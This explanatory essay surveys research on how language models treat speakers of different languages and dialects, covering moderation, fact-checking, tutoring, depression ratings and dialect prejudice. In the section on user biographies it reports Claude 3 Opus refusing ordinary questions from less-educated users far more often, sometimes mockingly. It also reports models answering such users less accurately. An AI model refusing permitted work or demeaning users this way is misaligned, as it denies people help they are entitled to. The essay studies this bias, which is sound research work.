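The pattern may not extend to African languages. In Mehrabi and colleagues' tests, the average difference between English and low-resource languages ranged from 0.13 points in favour of the low-resource languages to 0.21 points in favour of English, depending on the prompt. This comparison is less exact because the texts differed between languages.

Adjusting each language's scores by a fixed amount reduced the differences in acceptance by 61% on average. As with the confidence thresholds for Tamil, the developer needs examples in each language to work out the adjustment.

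### Wrongful removals and missed abuse

The answers in these tests came from chatbots, but a social media platform has to judge what people write to each other. Its filter can remove a harmless post or leave up an abusive one, and overall accuracy doesn't distinguish between these errors. Suppose 200 of 10,000 posts in Swahili are abusive. A filter that removes nothing is 98% accurate, and so is one that catches 150 of the abusive posts but also removes 150 harmless ones.

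For *Think Outside the Data*, Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025) interviewed 22 experts on automated moderation and language technology for Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic (the Arabic of north-west Africa) and Quechua, an indigenous language of the Andes. The paper cites documented cases in which platforms wrongly removed Tamil news articles as dangerous speech and reduced the visibility of Arabic posts about Palestine, and others in which they repeatedly failed to act on ethnic hate speech in Swahili.

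The interviews suggest several causes, some of them purely technical. Many older systems first reduce each word to its root, which is difficult in Tamil because one root can have thousands of forms. A researcher from Sri Lanka described how software shortened a Tamil word for nipples, common in sexual harassment, to a word for "sprout", so the filter did not flag it. Many users also mix Tamil and English in one sentence and write both in Latin letters, which makes it harder for software to identify a post's language.

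Other failures come from not knowing what words mean locally. In Kenya's 2007–08 election violence, people used *madoadoa*, Swahili for "spots", to spread hatred. By the 2022 election, a phrase from a popular song had replaced it, so a fixed list of banned words would have been out of date. In India, "shuttlecock" can be an insult aimed at Muslim women who wear the burka. Filters can also flag harmless words. According to a Swahili specialist, Google's toxicity filter, Perspective API, treated "fat" as an insult, although it can be a compliment in parts of Africa.

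Human moderators don't always correct these mistakes. One company assigned Kenyan moderators to label Swahili dialects they didn't understand, partly because its software couldn't tell the dialects apart. The moderators' labels then become training data for the next filter. Several of the experts blamed a lack of investment in languages that bring in little advertising money, and said platforms had cut off researchers' access to the posts they need to build better tools.

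Shahid and colleagues' interviews explain how errors arise but can't measure how common those errors are. Article 42 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to report the accuracy of their automated moderation separately for each official EU language. Those languages include Maltese and Irish, but not Tamil, Swahili, Arabic or Quechua.

### Older filters and current language models

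Most of the tools the experts named are older classifiers, such as Google's mBERT and Facebook's XLM-RoBERTa. These are much smaller than today's chatbots and learn from thousands of posts that people have labelled as harmful or harmless. A current language model can read the platform's rules in its prompt and apply them to a post without reducing words to their roots, so the "sprout" mistake is not evidence about GPT-6 or Claude.

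Some of the other problems could easily persist. A large model trained on little recent Kenyan text may not recognize that a song lyric is now used as a threat, even if it reasons well. Some of the interviewed researchers also said that large language models often misclassify posts that mix languages, although they gave no error rates. The decision models of November 2026 lost far more accuracy on toxic text in Swahili than their confidence suggested.

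Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that a single threshold would let more harmful text through in languages with less text on the web, while the interviews describe harmless posts disappearing as well. A platform that made its Swahili filter stricter would catch more abuse but also remove more ordinary conversation. To judge whether the change was worthwhile, it would need Swahili speakers to label a sample of both the posts it removed and the posts it left up.

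## Deciding whether a speaker is mistaken

An assistant that acts for people has to work out what they want, while a moderation filter only has to classify what they wrote. Working out what someone wants is difficult when they say or do something unexpected. Suppose a woman in Srinagar asks a kitchen assistant, in Kashmiri, to put salt in her tea. She may have said "salt" when she meant sugar. She may want salt, since salted tea is traditional in Kashmir. Or the system may have misunderstood the Kashmiri word. A warning helps only if she made a mistake. If she wants salt, the system should add it, and if it misunderstood her, it should ask again.

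A system that infers preferences from behaviour has the same problem even when nobody speaks. If the woman tips white powder into her cup, she may want salty tea and know that the jar holds salt, or she may want sweet tea and think it holds sugar. What people do depends on what they believe as well as what they want, so the system has to assume something about her beliefs before it can infer her preferences. If it wrongly assumes that she knows what is in the jar, it will learn to serve her salty tea when she wants sweet tea, and if it wrongly assumes that she is mistaken, it will make the opposite error.

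To decide whether a belief is mistaken, the system has to compare it with its own information about the jar, the tea and Kashmir. It can look things up, but then it has to judge whether the source is reliable. If it has less information about Kashmir than the speaker does, or reads Kashmiri badly, it can judge her mistaken when she is right.

### Who is wrong when they disagree

An invented example shows how much depends on the system's accuracy. A speaker and a system answer the same yes-or-no questions, and their errors are independent. The speaker is right 90% of the time and the system is right with probability *a*. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so the chance that it is the speaker is:

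P(speaker wrong) = 0.1*a* ÷ (0.1*a* + 0.9(1 − *a*))

For 1,000 questions, this gives:

| System's accuracy | Only the speaker is wrong | Only the system is wrong | Share of disagreements in which the speaker is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99 | 9 | 92% |
| 95% | 95 | 45 | 68% |
| 90% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 80% | 80 | 180 | 31% |

The two middle rows roughly match the accuracy of the English and Tamil answers that passed Du and colleagues' English confidence threshold. A system that corrected the speaker at every disagreement would be right about two-thirds of the time at 95% accuracy and about half the time at 90%. An overconfident system that still estimated its accuracy at 95% would not detect the difference. The speaker might not notice it either, because the correction may sound certain. Rathi and colleagues found that 18% of GPT-4o's strongly confident answers in Mandarin were wrong.

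Misreading the speaker makes an apparent disagreement weaker evidence that the speaker is mistaken. If the system answers 95% of the questions correctly but takes 5% of the speaker's statements to mean their opposite, it will register 176 disagreements in 1,000 questions instead of 140. The speaker is wrong in only about 51% of those 176 cases, and in 43 of them the speaker and the system actually agree.

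If a speaker and a system have both picked up the same false rumour, they will agree, so no disagreement will reveal the mistake. Suppose the speaker is right 90% of the time and the system 95%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 5 questions in 1,000, and the speaker is wrong in 68% of disagreements. If they share more errors and are both wrong on 30, the speaker alone is wrong on 70 and the system alone on 20. The speaker is then wrong in 78% of disagreements, but six times as many errors go unnoticed.

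A speaker can be more reliable than the system on local matters. On questions about her own town, she might be right 99% of the time and the system 80%. They would then disagree on 206 questions in 1,000, and she would be wrong on 8 of those. On a technical question about medicine, the system might be far more accurate than she is. A single rule for handling disagreements will therefore work badly, even for one person in one language.

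### What a character in a story believes

To tell a mistaken speaker from one with unusual wishes, a system has to keep track of what the speaker knows. Psychologists test this ability in children with stories in which somebody misses an event. In one story, a girl puts a ball in a basket and leaves the room, and another child moves the ball to a box. Children who can keep track of beliefs expect the girl to look in the basket when she returns.

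*XToM* (Chan, Yim and colleagues, 2025) tested ten language models on such stories, along with longer conversations and negotiations, in English, Chinese, German, French and Japanese. GPT-4o translated the English originals, and three people per language corrected the translations. The models answered fact questions about what had happened, such as where the ball is now, and belief questions about what a character thinks.

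In the conversations, every model answered the fact questions well in all five languages, but all except DeepSeek R1 did much worse on the belief questions. Llama 3.3 70B answered 58.8% of the belief questions correctly in English and 42.1% in Japanese. GPT-4o scored 11 points higher in Japanese than in Chinese, while DeepSeek R1 scored 84.3% in Chinese and 75.5% in English. Larger models answered the fact questions more consistently across languages, but not necessarily the belief questions.

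The models could find facts in the same conversations, so misreading probably doesn't explain most of their errors about beliefs. But the test may not measure belief tracking cleanly. Most models did better on questions about what one person thinks another believes than on questions about what one person believes, even though the first kind involves an extra step and should be harder. The test also leaves out low-resource languages, since all five of its languages have plenty of text. And each story states what really happened, so the test doesn't check whether models can allow for errors in their own information.

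### Claims in 47 languages

Fact-checking comes closer to the decision about the tea, because the model has to compare a claim with its stored knowledge. *Scaling Truth* (Qazi, Khan and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 5,000 claims in 47 languages that 174 professional organisations had already rated true or false. The models ranged from Llama 2 7B to OpenAI's o1-preview, so all are now old. For eight of them, the prompts included questions an ordinary user might ask, such as "Is this true?", in the language of the claim. Two people classified each reply as "true", "false" or "other", with any expression of doubt counted as "other".

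Only English, Portuguese, Spanish and Hindi had enough claims for separate results. When the models gave a definite verdict, they were right less often in Portuguese and Hindi than in English, by up to 4.3%. They also gave definite verdicts less often in Portuguese, Spanish and Hindi than in English.

This caution varied greatly by model. GPT-4 gave a verdict on 27% of the Portuguese claims and was right 81% of the time when it did, while Llama 2 7B gave a verdict on 82% and was right 63% of the time. At those rates, 1,000 claims would produce about 50 wrong verdicts from GPT-4 and 300 from Llama. A newspaper that can afford only the small model would get many more verdicts, but also about six times as many wrong ones.

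The test also makes the models look safer than they would be in conversation. Fact-checkers mostly investigate suspicious claims, and 59% of the claims in the test were false. Suppose a model correctly judges 81% of true claims and 81% of false ones. On this test, 86% of the claims it called false would be false. If it instead judged everything said by a person who is right 90% of the time, only 32% of the statements it called false would be false.

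Qazi and colleagues also compared 1,000 claims about the Global North (mostly richer countries) with 1,000 about the Global South. When they gave a verdict, five models, including o1-preview, were 6.2% to 12.1% less accurate on claims about the South. GPT-4o's drop of 3.9% was not statistically significant. These drops are mostly larger than those between languages, which suggests that a claim's subject matters at least as much as its language. But the two comparisons overlap, because many claims about India, for example, are in Hindi.

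The models probably lacked the facts rather than the ability to judge claims. In *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* (2025), models that received the right document judged 97% to 100% of claims correctly, and the gap between North and South was at most 2 points. In the other tests, which did not guarantee the right document, the gap was 14 to 29 points.

Finding the right document is harder in low-resource languages, where models need it most. Vykopal, Karamolegkou and colleagues (2026) found in *Investigating Language and Retrieval Bias in Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection* that language models are often much better at matching a new claim to an earlier fact-check in English and other high-resource languages than in low-resource ones. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025), which covers 61,500 claims in 30 languages, also reports weaker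 fact-checking in underrepresented languages. When a Swahili speaker repeats something true, a system may therefore lack the relevant knowledge and also fail to find the article that confirms the claim.

### Finding out why a student is wrong

A tutor has to work out what led a student to a wrong answer. For example, a student who gives 4 as the lowest common multiple of 8 and 4 has probably confused factors with multiples. Gupta, Pal Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Performance Biases of Large Language Models in Education*, had models choose the right explanation for such mistakes from four options. They also had models choose suitable feedback and tutor a weaker model that played the student. These are the average scores on the three tasks:

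| Language | Average score |
|---|---|
| English | 70.9% |
| Ukrainian | 67.8% |
| Arabic | 67.4% |
| Farsi | 66.2% |
| Hindi | 63.1% |
| Czech | 55.3% |
| Telugu | 49.7% |

The low Telugu average comes largely from Cohere's Command A and Mistral Large, whose makers don't officially support Telugu. Czech has more text than Telugu, but the Czech tutoring conversations switched distractingly between formal and informal speech. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash did best, with only moderate losses outside English.

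Gupta and colleagues machine-translated the material and found some of it harder to follow than the English, so they don't attribute the whole gap to the models. But all the models received the same translations, so translation quality probably isn't the main reason some did much worse than others in Telugu.

In the first task every student had given a wrong answer, and in the tutoring task the tutor model had the right answer. The results therefore don't show how often a model would correct a student who was right. *Large Language Models for Math Education in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) gives an example of how this could happen. A Claude model read "2 ms" as two milliseconds in English and calculated a speed of 0.004 metres per second. In Sinhala and Tamil it read the same time as two seconds and answered 4. Compared with that answer, a Tamil student's correct answer would seem wrong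 by a factor of a thousand. On optimisation problems, one model's accuracy in Tamil was only 52% (13 of 25).

Models can also find a misunderstanding where there is none. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) compared their diagnoses of students in mathematics tutoring conversations with human labels. When people had labelled a conversation as supporting no diagnosis, three models agreed only 40% of the time. In 35% of all such conversations, they instead reported a gap in the student's understanding of the concept, which was also their most common error for every other kind of difficulty. The paper's printed example is in English, so weak language skills probably don't explain these errors.

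Because the models made the same kind of error, checking with a second model adds little. Suppose a system and a speaker are each right 90% of the time. When they disagree, there is a 50% chance that the speaker is wrong. If a second, equally accurate model also disagrees with the speaker, that chance rises to 90% if the two models' errors are independent, but stays at 50% if they make exactly the same errors.

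### Judging depression and suicide risk

In mental health, a system may have to decide whether to take somebody's words at face value, since people with depression may play down their distress or describe it as a physical complaint. Xu and Hu (2026), in *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B rate the severity of depression in social media posts as minimal, mild, moderate or severe. Each post was in English and in a Chinese translation:

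| | GPT-4o | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in English | 44.6% | 44.7% |
| Accuracy in Chinese | 43.3% | 41.7% |
| Posts underestimated only in English | 11 | 17 |
| Posts underestimated only in Chinese | 43 | 46 |

Accuracy was poor in both languages and differed by at most 3 points, but both models were much more likely to underestimate severity in Chinese. The difference was largest for moderate and severe depression, where underestimating is most dangerous.

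Xu and Hu suggest that the models apply different standards in the two languages, possibly because their Chinese training text reflects different attitudes to mental illness. They chose two high-resource languages to make weak comprehension a less likely explanation. GPT-4o's errors support their view. It overestimated 38 posts only in English and 19 only in Chinese, so its Chinese ratings were lower overall, not just less accurate. Poor comprehension would normally cause more errors in both directions. Qwen3 did not show this pattern for overestimates.

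Translation could have contributed if it made the Chinese versions sound calmer than the originals, although a different translation system gave broadly similar results. The models also missed stigmatising remarks about mental illness more often in Chinese than in English. Qwen3 detected 54.7% of the English conversations containing such remarks and 44.1% of the Chinese ones.

There is less evidence for languages with fewer resources. *Large Language Models for Mental Health* (Raihan, Puspo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on posts in Arabic, Bengali, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish and Thai. It used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses cases or raises false alarms. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given five examples, scored 0.91 in Bengali and 0.76 in Spanish. This difference may not reflect how well the model understands each language, because the Bengali posts were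 about depression and the Spanish ones about suicidal thoughts, and different teams had collected and labelled them.

Raihan and colleagues also translated each collection into English and back, and had the models rate both versions of the posts. They report that the damage from translation varied by language. But with step-by-step prompting, GPT-4o's score fell by exactly 0.07 on all eight collections, and Gemma 2's fell by exactly 0.20 on seven of them. Such different collections would normally give less uniform results, so these figures need an explanation before anyone relies on them.

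### Weak competence and prejudice

A system can also understand a speaker perfectly well and still treat him worse because of prejudice. In the calculation about disagreements, prejudice lowers the system's estimate of the speaker's accuracy, whereas weak competence lowers the system's own accuracy. Suppose the system is right 95% of the time and the speaker 90%, but the system assumes from the speaker's language that he is right only 70% of the time. When they disagree, it will put the chance that he is mistaken at 89%, but the true chance is 68%. More training in his language would not correct that assumption.

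Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, looked for such assumptions in ten models, including GPT-5 Mini. They used 350 Wikipedia articles in seven regional varieties, such as Bavarian and Low German, with a standard German version of each. In one test, a model read an article in both versions, as if by two writers, and assigned each of ten adjectives to one of them. The bias score is:

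bias = share of the dialect writer's adjectives that fit the stereotype + share of the standard writer's adjectives that fit the opposite − 1

If four of the five adjectives given to the dialect writer mean "uneducated" and four of the five given to the other writer mean "educated", the score is 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. A score of 0 means no bias. GPT-5 Mini scored 1.0, the maximum, for "uneducated". In another test, the models made decisions such as which writer should apply for work as a farmworker and which as a psychiatrist. GPT-5 Mini scored 0.91, which means it followed the stereotype in more than 95% of its decisions.

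A model might give such answers only because it mistakes dialect for bad spelling. To test this, Bui and colleagues replaced the dialect text with standard German in which they had randomly changed about half the words. The models were generally more biased against dialect than against this damaged text. This is good but not conclusive evidence against the explanation, because the dialect may still have been harder to read.

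In their other check, the model had no writing to misread. It saw only a statement that one person writes in, say, the Alemannic dialect and the other in standard German. The bias was usually stronger than when the model read the dialect itself. In the decision test, naming the dialect and showing it gave significantly different scores in 52 of 60 comparisons, and naming it produced the greater bias in 88% of those. Larger models were also usually more biased than smaller ones from the same family, even though larger models should normally understand dialect better.

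The scores probably exaggerate how strong the prejudice is. The models had to choose between two writers, so even a slight preference could produce an extreme score if it was consistent. Some associations may also be partly accurate, since more dialect speakers live in the countryside. Such accuracy can't justify the job decisions, because the two writers differed only in how they wrote.

### African American Language and inferred preferences

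Reward models infer people's preferences directly. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 of them on the same material in mainstream American English and in African American Language, a variety with its own grammar and pronunciation. All 17 were less accurate on the African American Language version, by 4 points on average, and the difference was statistically significant for 12 of them.

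In one example, a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. The reward model preferred a refusal when the question was in mainstream English, but preferred an answer that gave out a number when the question was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

This drop in accuracy could come from weak competence, prejudice or the translations, which were made using fixed rules. All 17 models gave higher scores to the mainstream English versions of these answers. On pairs of human-written texts, only six models significantly favoured mainstream English, while nine significantly favoured African American Language. Unnatural wording in the translations therefore probably explains part of the result.

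### The same question from a different user

Another way to look for prejudice is to change the description of the user but not the question. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put short biographies before 1,817 multiple-choice questions in English, varying the user's education, command of English and country of origin. The researchers presented the paper in January 2026 at AAAI, a large AI conference (MIT News, 2026), but the models are much older: GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B.

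On questions about common misconceptions, all three models were significantly less accurate for users with little education or weak English than when there was no user biography. On science questions, GPT-4's drops in accuracy were small and not significant. Among highly educated users, country of origin made essentially no difference to GPT-4's or Llama 3's performance, but Claude did worse when the user came from Iran.

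Claude 3 Opus also refused almost 11% of questions from less educated users with weak English, compared with 3.6% when the prompt included no user biography. GPT-4 refused almost no questions in either case. Poole-Dayan and colleagues judged 43.7% of Claude's refusals to less educated users condescending or mocking. In one, Claude described a question as outside "your life experiences in your small village", although it could answer the same question for other users.

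The question stayed the same, so a failure to understand it can't explain why the models did worse. Prejudice is a plausible explanation, but some of Claude's replies imitated broken English, so Claude may sometimes have treated the biography as a character to play. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also warn that some of their biographies were caricatures. A chatbot that learns about a user over months of conversation might react less strongly, or it might gather far more information that it could misuse.

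### Telling the causes apart

Together, these studies provide several tests that a developer could use when a system treats speakers of one language worse:

| Test | Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Supply a document that contains the answer | The gap disappears | Missing knowledge |
| Ask a simple factual question about what the speaker said | The model gets it wrong | Poor comprehension |
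| Compare the speaker's text with standard text full of random errors | The model judges the speaker more harshly | Prejudice, unless the speaker's text is harder to read |
| Name the speaker's language without showing any of it | The model treats the speaker worse | Prejudice |
| Keep the question and change the biography | The answers get worse | Prejudice or role-playing |

None of these studies applied the last three tests to speakers of languages such as Yoruba, Telugu or Amharic. The German study comes closest, because Low German and the two varieties of Frisian it includes have little text, and many linguists consider them separate languages. But the stereotypes it uses come from research on how Germans see dialect speakers, and a model may associate different traits with someone who writes Yoruba.

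Nor did any of the studies measure how often a model corrects a speaker of a low-resource language who is right. A researcher could do so with true statements in English and Yoruba, each with a description of the speaker. These invented results show the share of true statements that a model calls false:

| | Statement in English | Statement in Yoruba |
|---|---|---|
| Described as a native English speaker | 5% | 12% |
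| Described as a native Yoruba speaker | 9% | 16% |

Changing only the description adds 4 points, which poor comprehension of Yoruba can't explain. Changing only the language of the statement adds 7 points, some of which could still come from prejudice, because the text itself shows that the speaker knows Yoruba. The researcher could reduce this uncertainty by having the model translate each statement into English and excluding the ones it misread.
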